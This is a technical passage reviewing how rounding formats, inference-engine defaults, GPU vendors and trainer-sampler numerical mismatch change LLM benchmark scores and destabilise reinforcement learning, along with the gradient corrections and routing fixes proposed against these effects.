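*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and FP16. Nine problems were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 answers flipped while accuracy differed by just one point (27% in BF16, 28% in FP16). If the direction of each flip were random, a net shift of four points would have been unremarkable, so the small difference is partly luck. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 66% with its proper chat format, had only two flips per hundred problems. The Qwen test used a bare prompt that suited the model poorly, which may have left more of its answers on the border between right and wrong.

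Different text often leads to the same result. When the Qwen model wrote short programs for the HumanEval benchmark, only 26.2% of its outputs matched token for token between the two formats, but 97.6% gave the same outcome when run.

In BF16, the reasoning model's AIME accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve runs. That is about the most that random outcomes on 30 problems would produce, since the share of heads in 30 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Twelve runs give only a rough estimate, and the standard deviation was 5.4 points on the A100s and 11.8 on the L40S GPUs. Even at 5.4 points, a single greedy run on AIME in BF16 is not much more informative than a single random sample.

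Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling, drawing 16 answers to each AIME problem at temperature 0.7 and comparing average accuracy across six configurations. If each configuration in effect draws fresh answers, averaging 16 should reduce a spread of 5.4 points to a quarter of that, about 1.4. The measured spread was close to this, at 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers per problem, the spread was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so FP32 no longer had an advantage. Yuan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the small number of problems. Enough sampling can therefore compensate for BF16's coarser rounding when measuring average accuracy.

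Scores vary more with long reasoning because longer answers contain more near-ties between candidate tokens, and an early change leaves more room for the model to switch methods or make a new mistake. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* found that outputs matched exactly across numerical formats 10 to 15 percentage points less often for reasoning-tuned models than for instruction-tuned models of the same size. Near-ties were also 1.7 times as frequent in the reasoning-tuned models.

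Answer length explains only part of the contrast on AIME. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves only about 11% of those problems, so it fails most of them regardless of rounding, and few of its answers can flip between right and wrong. On MATH500, where all the models solve a fair share of the problems, the BF16 spreads were 1.0 and 1.6 points for the two reasoning models and 0.8 and 0.9 for the two instruction-tuned ones. The widest swings therefore need long answers, a small test and many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

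### Engine settings and engine arithmetic

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference engines with a reference implementation, Hugging Face's transformers library. They tested five models of 4 to 30 billion weights on four benchmarks. Every run used one H100 GPU, FP16, temperature zero and one request at a time. They applied each model's chat format themselves so that every engine would receive the same prompt.

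The largest difference was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K. The table shows the model's accuracy in each engine, and its accuracy after the experimenters removed one of two hidden defaults.

| Engine | Original score | Without the extra start token | Without the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47% | – | – |
| vLLM | 78.32% | – | – |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | – | – |
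| SGLang | 78.24% | – | – |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% | – |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% |

Four of the six programs agree to within 0.23 points. LMDeploy and Ollama (a popular program for running models on personal computers) added a start-of-text token to a formatted prompt that already had one. Removing the duplicate brought LMDeploy's score into line with the other four. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes any token that has already appeared less likely. This is a poor setting for arithmetic because a worked solution has to repeat its numbers.

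Pape and colleagues removed Ollama's two defaults separately but not together. The gains were 7.35 and 11.67 points, which add up to more than the whole 16.6-point gap. The two effects must therefore overlap, and the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the gap they leave unexplained. But Ollama is built on llama.cpp, which scored 78.24% without these defaults, so settings probably explain nearly all of the gap, with a few tenths of a point left for rounding. The results for Llama 3.1 8B also suggest this. It scored 9.9 points below the reference in Ollama, and the two corrections recovered 8.3 and 1.7 points.

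A repeat on L40 GPUs supports this explanation. The spread for the DeepSeek model was 17.2 points, and Ollama and LMDeploy again scored lowest. Switching GPUs changed each engine's GSM8K score by less than one point.

The Qwen3 models show the numerical effects more clearly, because their chat format has no start token to duplicate. On GSM8K, the best and worst of the six engines differed by 0.4 points for the 4-billion-weight model and 0.1 points for the 30-billion-weight model. On GPQA, they differed by 4.1 and 5.3 points, or about 8 and 10 of the 198 questions, which is roughly the gap that random flips in answers would produce across six engines.

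Switching off one optimization at a time also moved scores in no consistent direction. For the DeepSeek model on GPQA, disabling prefix caching raised the score by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 in llama.cpp. Disabling CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations to save time, moved scores by up to 1.5 points in either direction. When two tokens had exactly equal logits, LMDeploy's choice depended on the outcome of a race between parallel operations. Making it always pick the lower-numbered token, as PyTorch does, lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points and changed most other scores very little.

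That tie-breaking rule reversed one ranking. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the five models ranked in the same order with the other engine as with transformers. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where the DeepSeek model scored half a point above Qwen3 4B instead of 2.5 points below it. With the corrected rule, it was again 2.5 points below. Engine choice is unlikely to change the order of models whose scores are far apart, but it can easily do so when scores are close.

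In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer case of scores differing for a reason other than rounding. They tested three models with about a billion weights each in five frameworks, including LangChain, a toolkit for building applications around a model. LangChain called the same loaded model as the Hugging Face baseline, so the arithmetic was the same. With greedy decoding, its scores for Llama-3.2-1B still differed from the baseline by an average of 4.9 points, because LangChain formatted the prompts differently.

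The same study attributes another gap to kernels, but a difference in default settings could also explain it. vLLM matched the baseline to within about 0.1 points for the Llama and Gemma models but differed by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen is also the only one of the three whose default repetition penalty differs between the two programs (1.1 in Hugging Face and 1.0 in vLLM). The greedy test fixed the temperature, seed and answer length, but its description does not mention the penalty. The cause is unresolved, and repeating the comparison with equal penalties would show whether the penalty contributed to the gap.

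Masoudian and colleagues estimate that 39% of the variance between frameworks under default settings remains under greedy decoding. That share includes differences in prompt formatting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. Their count of changed answers matters more for evaluators, because in almost every case where more than 5% of answers flipped, the flip rate exceeded the change in score. The flip rate for Llama-3.2-1B reached 48% on one test of social bias.

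Readers of a published score often cannot find out which engine produced it. Pape and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and checked samples by hand. They identified 9,018 papers whose researchers had run open-weight models themselves. Three quarters linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that did not, only 36% named the engine. For 3,860 papers, or 43% of the 9,018, a GitHub repository listed the software it needed, though such lists may leave out version numbers.

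### Chips from different manufacturers

Moving a model to another manufacturer's chip changes the arithmetic in ways that engine settings do not control. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, traced one cause by multiplying the same matrices on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. The two chips disagreed on most of the 15,552 outputs even when the researchers' own kernel added blocks of products in a fixed order. Adding the products one at a time made all the outputs agree. The difference therefore came from the chips' built-in matrix instructions, which add several products at once and do so differently on the two chips.

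These differences often changed the generated text. With greedy decoding in BF16, the two chips gave identical responses to 93.5% of questions for Jais, an 8-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged only 12.5 tokens. The share was 16% for Llama-3.1-8B, 34% for OLMoE and less than 1% for Qwen1.5-MoE. OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so a tiny difference in a router's score can change which weights process the token. Running both chips in FP32 made 98.4% of OLMoE's responses identical. Using FP32 only on the AMD chip moved OLMoE's logits further from the NVIDIA chip's BF16 logits, because the AMD chip no longer rounded where the NVIDIA chip did.

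Fuadi and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate OLMoE's token probabilities, once with OLMoE running on NVIDIA hardware and once on AMD. Everything else was the same, and repeating the NVIDIA run reproduced the small model bit for bit. The two small models gave different answers to 431 MMLU questions (3.1%), but their accuracy differed by only 0.2 points. Both scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so for many questions their top options must have been nearly tied. Changing the order of the training data changed 2,445 answers.

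In the largest comparison of chips, the choice of chip had a small effect on accuracy. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested models on questions about long documents, running each set-up eight times. For seven models at temperature zero, accuracy differed by 0.2 to 0.9 points between NVIDIA H200 and AMD MI300X servers. The rate of invented answers differed by up to 2.6 points. That largest gap was for Qwen3-235B, but the model's rate also differed by 2.4 points between two H200 servers. For all six models where Roig compared the two, changing the temperature affected accuracy more than changing the chip.

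The one exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which invented answers to 14.4% of the relevant questions on the AMD servers and 6.4% on the NVIDIA servers. Roig suspects that software caused the difference, because the two groups of servers ran vLLM versions about two months apart. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it would fit the engine comparisons, where the biggest gaps came from unintended software differences.

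A study's conclusions can stay the same even when most of the model's outputs change. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, investigated how much a model's score depends on its harness, meaning the prompts, token limits and answer-reading code around it. For example, they tested whether a small model scored better with its reasoning switched off than with its reasoning cut short by a token limit. They repeated the analysis of one model on a second type of NVIDIA GPU, at temperature zero and with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on. That mode does not guarantee identical outputs across GPU types, and 58% of the token sequences changed, but every verdict on their main hypotheses stayed the same. A different model, rerun on the same type of GPU, gave the same answers to all 799 test questions.

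These verdicts were easier to reproduce than exact scores would have been. They came from comparing two settings on the same GPU, so a shift that affected both equally would cancel out, and Xu and Chen had decided in advance how large a difference would count. Only one model ran on both GPUs, so the result shows that conclusions can stay the same when the GPU changes, but not how often they do.

### A precision fault that evaluations missed

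In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had got worse. That September, the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the problem to three overlapping infrastructure faults. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third began with a mismatch of numeric formats on Google's TPU chips.

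To pick each token, the server first had to find the most probable candidates. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to FP32 because the TPU handles that format natively. Different steps then produced different results for which token was most probable, and the server sometimes dropped the most probable token from the candidates. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024.

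In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. Removing it exposed a different bug. To save time, the server used an approximate method to find the top candidates, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Unrelated changes, such as whether a debugging tool was running, could also make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more of the calculation to FP32, accepting a small loss of speed.

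Anthropic's checks missed this software error even though it was much more serious than ordinary rounding. The company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before a release and tries changes on a small group of servers first. It said these evaluations did not pick up the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong token in the middle of a solution may therefore leave the final answer and the score unchanged. The faults also affected hardware platforms at different rates, which made the complaints look inconsistent, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users had found faulty. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

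## How do numerical differences between trainer and sampler disturb reinforcement learning?

Rounding differences between two engines change some of a model's answers. In an evaluation, this doesn't affect the weights, but in RL the answers determine the next weight update, so a rounding difference in one step can affect every later step. Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) described this problem after comparing vLLM with FSDP, a widely used training program, on a model with 32 billion weights. With the same weights loaded in both, some tokens had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

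### The gradient the trainer actually computes

Let π be the trainer's policy and μ the sampler's policy at the same weights. The intended policy gradient for a prompt x is an average over responses drawn from π:

g = E_{y∼π} [ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ].

But the sampler writes the responses and the trainer differentiates, so the system computes

ĝ = E_{y∼μ} [ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ].

Writing both averages as sums over all possible responses and subtracting gives the bias:

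ĝ − g = Σ_y [ μ(y|x) − π(y|x) ] · A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

Responses that the sampler gives a higher probability than the trainer does get too much weight, and those it gives a lower probability get too little. Larger batches reduce the random error in ĝ but not this bias. The estimate ĝ is also not the gradient of the sampler's own expected reward, because that would require ∇ log μ, and inference engines don't compute gradients.

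The bias can make a token more or less likely even when it is no better or worse than the alternative. Suppose the trainer gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the sampler gives the first one 0.52. Both lead to equally good answers, each with an advantage of 1. The gradient for the first token's logit is then +0.5 when the sampler picks that token and −0.5 when it picks the other. If the responses came from the trainer's policy, these gradients would average to zero. With responses from the sampler, the average is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the trainer makes the first token more likely. If both advantages were −1, the trainer would make it less likely by the same amount.

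*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this part of the bias the drift. It pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's where the expected advantage is positive, and pushes them away where it is negative. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over all the responses to a prompt, but the expected advantage still varies within a response. It is positive partway through a good solution and negative after a mistake.

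### Why clipping misses the mismatch

GRPO takes its clipping rule from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). As Qi and colleagues write it, the ratio for token t is

r_t = π_θ(y_t) / π_θ′(y_t),

where θ′ stands for the weights that generated the response, θ for the current weights, and both probabilities are conditional on the earlier tokens. Both also come from the trainer. At the first update after sampling, θ equals θ′, so the ratio is exactly 1 for every token, even one with a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP. The sampler's probability appears nowhere in the rule.

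Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, make the omission explicit by splitting the full ratio in two:

π_θ / μ_θ′ = (π_θ / π_θ′) · (π_θ′ / μ_θ′).

The first factor is the update ratio, which the trainer clips. The second is the mismatch ratio, which standard GRPO in effect sets to 1.

Li, Zhou and Lan tested the effect of a deliberately coarse sampler by training Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles. The model reached 46.5% accuracy with a BF16 sampler. With an FP8 sampler, it reached 26.4% using a plain policy gradient with one update per batch, and 26.2% using PPO with four. Without clipping, the four updates reduced accuracy to zero. Clipping therefore prevented the damage from extra updates but recovered none of the accuracy lost to the mismatch.

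Some systems put the sampler's reported probability in the denominator instead. The clip then responds to the mismatch, but the ratio differs from 1 before any weight has changed, which uses up part of the clipping range.

### How small differences add up over a response

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so differences in log-probability add up across tokens. The KL divergence between the trainer's and sampler's policies over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

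The divergence per token is typically 0.001. Over a response of 4,096 tokens, this adds up to an average of about 4.1 for the natural logarithm of μ(y|x)/π(y|x), so a typical response of that length is about 60 times as probable under the sampler as under the trainer. For a response of 400 tokens, the factor would be only 1.5.

The gradient error can grow faster than the length of the response. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, under mild assumptions, this error is at most a constant times T², where T is the number of tokens. One factor of T comes from adding up the errors at all the tokens. The other comes from the sampler and trainer disagreeing about how likely the preceding text was, a disagreement that increases with every token. When they trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000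 and 4,000 at around step 100. That raises the bound by a factor of 9 to 16, although the actual error may have grown much less.

A large total mismatch does not always ruin the gradient. With Li, Zhou and Lan's FP8 sampler, the total difference in log-probability reached 8.9 nats on long responses. After they removed the drift, the remaining bias was no larger than the ordinary noise in the gradient. The effect of a mismatch therefore depends on how it correlates with the advantages as well as on its size.

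### Can rounding alone make training collapse?

Thinking Machines used its batch-invariant kernels to compare three RL runs on mathematics problems, using a model with about 8 billion weights and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the first run, the engineers ignored the mismatch. In the second, they applied importance weighting, which multiplies each contribution to the gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. In the third, they also changed the training software so that the trainer and sampler gave bitwise identical probabilities.

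The reward in the uncorrected run collapsed partway through training. At about step 318, the loss and the KL divergence between trainer and sampler both spiked. The other two runs continued smoothly. The divergence stayed near 0.001 in the weighted run, with occasional spikes, and at exactly zero in the run where trainer and sampler were numerically identical. The company reports only one run of each kind, and RL runs can fail for many reasons, so these results suggest but don't prove that the numerical mismatch caused the collapse.

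*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence. Zhong and colleagues built a sampler, VeXact, that shares its model code and kernels with the trainer and adds numbers in a fixed order, so that both programs compute bit-for-bit identical probabilities. They then trained models with either VeXact or vLLM and kept everything else the same.

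Their first comparison used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a single update per batch and no clipping, so neither old weights nor clipping could explain any difference. The second used GRPO with several updates per batch, and they tried both versions of the clipped ratio.

| Experiment | Measure | With vLLM | With VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Training reward | fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | reached 0.753 |
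| same | Reward on AIME 2024 | fell from 0.293 to 0.067 | reached 0.534 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B, trainer's probability in the denominator | Training reward | fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then near zero after step 1,665 | about 0.93 |
| same, sampler's probability in the denominator | Training reward | fell to about 0.4 | about 0.93 |

VeXact also remained stable in GRPO runs with two other random seeds, a second dataset and a small Llama model. The first model in the table is a mixture-of-experts model, whose routing can amplify small numerical differences. But vLLM runs also deteriorated with the 1.7-billion-weight model, which has no routing. In these set-ups, numerical mismatch was enough to cause the collapse. Zhong and colleagues changed all the numerical differences at once, so their result does not show which kernels were responsible. They also tested only mathematical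 tasks. Other runs may collapse because of a faulty reward or a badly chosen learning rate.

Standard estimates of how far the policy had moved, calculated with the trainer's probability in the denominator, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps even though the reward was already falling. These estimates use the same ratio as the clip, so they also miss the mismatch. Meanwhile, the mismatch had shifted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages (those in below-average responses) than for tokens with positive advantages, whereas random noise would have affected both equally.

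### A few tokens account for much of the disagreement

Although the difference averages 0.001 per token, it varies greatly between tokens. Zhong and colleagues found that the average difference in log-probability within a batch was small, but the largest was often near 1, so one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. In one response to an AIME problem, the sampler wrote "The problem states that", while the trainer's most probable continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break.

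Wu and Xu sampled tokens from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with vLLM in BF16 and rescored them with Hugging Face software in FP32. For 11.5% of the tokens, the importance ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05, a quarter of the usual clipping allowance of 0.2. The share may be different for trainers that run in BF16, as many do.

The largest ratios tend to occur at tokens the model considers unlikely. Yu and colleagues derive an exact formula for the mismatch ratio k of a token to which the trainer gives probability p:

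k − 1 = (1 − p) · (e^ε − 1).

Here ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). If ε is 0.1, a token with probability 0.99 has a ratio of 1.001, and one with probability 0.01 has a ratio of 1.104. In their measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of ε hardly depended on the token's probability, so the factor 1 − p accounts for most of the difference in ratio between likely and unlikely tokens. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the difference in log-probability that contains the same factor. A response of several thousand tokens drawn at temperature one will contain many unlikely tokens, even though they are rare in any one sentence.

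Some cases can be far worse. In *LongCat-Next*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) trained a model with RL to answer questions about images and examined responses that degenerated into garbled text. Often only one or a few tokens had set off the failure. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 under the sampler and about 0.01 under the trainer, while the other tokens in the response differed by around 0.001. The natural logarithm of 0.4/0.01 is 3.7, so one such token contributes almost as much to the log-ratio as 4,096 ordinary tokens.

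Once the sampler has chosen a token to which the trainer assigns almost no probability, the model has to continue from it. The rest of the response becomes unreliable, and the trainer updates the model on the whole response. As more responses contained such a token, the gradients grew, the policy became more random, and the reward eventually fell. These are correlations, though the team also found that training was stable when it discarded every response with a large disagreement between trainer and sampler or unusually high randomness.

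### Does the mismatch feed on itself?

Many runs improve for hundreds of steps before they collapse, even though rounding is present from the first step. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a vicious cycle to explain this. Four of their GRPO runs had failed while training a 14-billion-parameter model to use software tools. The failures occurred both with one update per batch and with several, which led them to suspect the software rather than the algorithm. They have since revised their article to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

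*LongCat-Next* describes how such a cycle could work. The sampler occasionally produces a token to which the trainer assigns a very low probability. Training on the response can make that token more likely, and the policy becomes more random. The sampler then draws more unlikely tokens, whose probabilities differ most between the two programs. The next batch therefore has a larger mismatch and a more biased gradient.

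Zhang and colleagues found evidence that the mismatch depends on the state of the model. In their runs it grew with the gradient noise, and validation accuracy collapsed at about the same time, near step 300. Cutting the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch low, which would not happen if the rounding error were fixed. They also argue that the slower run was not just the same run at a tenth of the speed, because its progress followed a different pattern. They hypothesize that training moves the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects.

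Li, Zhou and Lan found no such growth. The numerical difference between their FP8 sampler and the trainer stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout training. The difference grew a hundredfold only when the sampler kept its original weights while the trainer moved on, as can happen in systems that generate and train at the same time. They explain this second case with a simple recurrence. Let Δ be the total weight change since the sampler last received new weights, and η the learning rate. The bias is roughly −MΔ for some matrix M, so

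Δ_next ≈ (I − ηM) Δ + ηg.

Each update enlarges the accumulated error in any direction where M has a negative eigenvalue, and the larger error biases the next update more. Copying the trainer's weights to the sampler resets Δ to zero and stops this feedback.

That loop cannot explain the collapse in Zhong and colleagues' REINFORCE runs, where the trainer and sampler started each batch with the same weights. The constant difference that Li, Zhou and Lan measured doesn't rule out slower feedback, because their runs used small models and lasted only 40 steps. The collapses in the longer experiments began around step 300.

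There is fairly strong evidence that mismatch can start a collapse and that it rises as the collapse develops. It is less certain whether the rising mismatch worsens the collapse or only results from it. A deteriorating model produces more unlikely tokens, which increases the measured mismatch whatever caused the deterioration. Telling which is true would require an experiment that holds the mismatch at a fixed size above zero while the policy changes, and none of these studies did that.

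### The deployment gap

Even if the gradient for π were unbiased, the weights that maximise expected reward under π might not maximise it under μ, the policy that answers users. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap. Importance weighting doesn't remove it, because it corrects the gradient to improve π. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that RL should optimise the inference policy rather than the training policy.

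Zhong and colleagues suspected this gap when their GRPO run with the sampler's probability in the denominator lost reward without a comparable spike in the loss. They thought the trainer was improving its own probabilities in ways that did not carry over to the sampler. To check, they recomputed the probabilities of earlier responses after each of the first 10 updates of Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics. An update should make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, but 17.3% of the tokens moved the wrong way with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact. The test covers only the start of training, so it doesn't show that these errors caused the later drop in reward.

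Qi and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance non-trivial, but its size probably depends on how far the trainer and sampler have diverged. One finished reasoning model scored about the same in all three formats they tried. The gap should matter more for weights from a run where the mismatch had already grown large.

Developers can see part of the gap between trainer and sampler during training, because the reward is computed on responses that the sampler generated. An outside evaluator may use a third program, with its own rounding and default settings, and so test a policy that differs from both the one the developer trained and the one the developer sampled from.

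## Which remedies stop the collapse, and what do they show about its cause?

Developers can correct the gradient for the mismatch between trainer and sampler, reduce the mismatch itself, or update the weights more cautiously so that the mismatch does less damage. Each approach has prevented collapse in some experiments, and most have failed in others. These results are also evidence about the cause, because the remedies act on different parts of the process and the researchers who proposed them disagree about which part is at fault.

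### Correcting the gradient

Importance sampling kept one of Thinking Machines' runs stable. It weights each response by K, the trainer's probability for the response divided by the sampler's. This removes the gradient bias but can make the estimate extremely noisy, because K is the product of the per-token ratios. At a KL divergence of 0.001 per token, log K has a variance of about 8.2 over 4,096 tokens. If log K is normally distributed, the average of K² is then about 3,600, so 3,600 weighted responses carry roughly as much information as one response drawn from the trainer's own policy. For 400-token responses, the average of K² is only 2.2.

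Practical methods limit the weights and accept some bias in return.

| Method | Weight for a ratio of k |
|---|---|
| Exact importance sampling | k |
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | k, but at most C |
| Masked importance sampling (MIS) | k if k ≤ C, otherwise 0 |
| IcePop | k if α ≤ k ≤ β, otherwise 0 |

With C = 2, truncation turns a ratio of 5 into a weight of 2, and masking turns it into 0. IcePop also drops tokens with very low ratios, while the other methods keep them at low weights. Yao and colleagues applied truncation to single tokens, and Liu and colleagues applied both truncation and masking to whole responses.

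Token-level weights are much less noisy, since one extreme token cannot rescale an entire response. But they correct only the choice of each token given the text before it, and ignore how likely the sampler was to write that text. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, worked out when this is good enough. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ, with δ small, then

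K = (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

because products of two small numbers are negligible. Replacing K with this sum turns the response-level gradient into the token-level one. The approximation needs the sum itself to be small, however. At a KL divergence of 0.001 per token, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.45 over 100 tokens and 2.9 over 4,096, so the approximation is poor for long responses.

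Corrections added to GRPO also take more compute, because the trainer needs an extra forward pass to calculate the sampled tokens' probabilities under its old weights. Qi and colleagues estimate that this pass takes about 25% of training compute, assuming a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass. A plain policy gradient avoids the extra pass by dividing the probability under the current weights directly by the sampler's probability. None of these ratios can reflect updates too small to change the BF16 weights, because the trainer and sampler both compute with the same rounded copy.

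### Which corrections work?

Different corrections prevented collapse in different experiments. When Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in BF16, token-level truncation only delayed the collapse, while sequence-level masking prevented it, but the model learned slowly. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, token-level truncation was the only correction they tried that prevented the collapse near step 300. With most of the others, training collapsed more completely than it did without correction.

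Yu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics with three random seeds for each method. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
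| Token-level truncation | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Sequence-level truncation | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Sequence-level masking | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |

For the second and third models, most differences between corrections are about as large as the differences between seeds. Even the uncorrected runs ended above their starting accuracy, so the comparison is better evidence about the size of the gains than about preventing collapse.

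Yu and colleagues' own method, calibrated importance sampling, caps a token's weight at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token and λ is 2.3. The cap is higher for unlikely tokens to allow for their larger ratios. A fixed cap of 2 starts to reduce the weight of a token with a probability of 0.01 when the two programs' odds differ by a factor of 2, but it doesn't affect a token with a probability of 0.99 until the factor exceeds 101. The calibrated cap takes effect at a factor of 3.3 for both tokens.

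A badly chosen cap can do more harm than the mismatch. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13, which truncates about as many tokens as the calibrated cap, the first model's average fell to 8.9%. When they kept the calibrated cap but raised the lowest weights, it fell to 6.0%. They attribute the first failure to the truncation of unlikely tokens, but the average did not fall this far in the uncorrected run, which gives every token a weight of 1.

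Zhong and colleagues compared corrections with a run that had no mismatch in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. They came closest to matching that run when they both truncated the weights of individual tokens and discarded whole responses with a large total mismatch. Discarding responses alone matched it less closely. The combination may still discard useful responses, and developers without a reference run have to find the thresholds by trial and error.

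### When the two programs choose different experts

Extreme ratios are especially common in mixture-of-experts models, where rounding can change which sub-networks, or experts, the router selects for a token. If two experts score 2.0001 and 2.0000 and only one more can be selected, a tiny rounding error can reverse their order and change the layer's output by far more than the error itself.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often routers choose different experts in training and inference. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, an inference program, and ran the same text through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs was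 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without separate experts). Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

Their remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the sampler chose and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes its own router scores s and gives chosen expert i the weight

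exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j),

where the sum runs over the sampler's chosen experts. The choice of experts is fixed, but the gradient still flows through the scores, so the router can learn. Replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075 and slowed training by about 3%.

The next table shows GRPO runs of up to 180 steps with one update per batch. Each score is the highest average on four mathematics tests reached during the run. One set of runs started from the base model and the other from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

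| Remedy | Collapse (fine-tuned start) | Best score | Collapse (base start) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | step 60 | 62.2 | step 105 | 61.7 |
| Token-level truncation | step 105 | 66.2 | none | 69.2 |
| Replay | none | 71.8 | none | 70.7 |
| Both | none | 70.1 | none | 69.2 |

In the run that collapsed at step 60, the two programs' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for 10% of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%. Replay also prevented collapse in a run on software engineering tasks and in one with DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Adding truncation to replay didn't help, probably because replay had left little mismatch to correct.

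Zheng and colleagues point out that replay introduces its own bias, because the trainer improves a model with imposed expert choices, which differs slightly from the model that chooses its own experts. An older form of replay reuses the choices that the trainer made with its old weights. This leaves the first update of each batch unbiased but does not correct the trainer's disagreement with the sampler. In experiments that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a 30-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues found that with one update per batch, a basic policy gradient with importance weights was the most stable option. With several updates per batch, stable training required both clipping and replay.

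Routing does not account for all the extra mismatch. Yu and colleagues measured the spread of the differences between the log-probabilities that two programs gave to the same candidate tokens. The spread was 0.08 for a dense model. For a mixture-of-experts model, it was 0.34 at positions where the programs chose different experts in at least one layer, but still 0.24 where they chose the same experts in all 24 layers. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from different routing of earlier tokens, which affects later tokens through attention. The data can't show whether it does, because the programs agreed on the routing of all preceding text for only 0.25% of tokens.

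### Switching from BF16 to FP16

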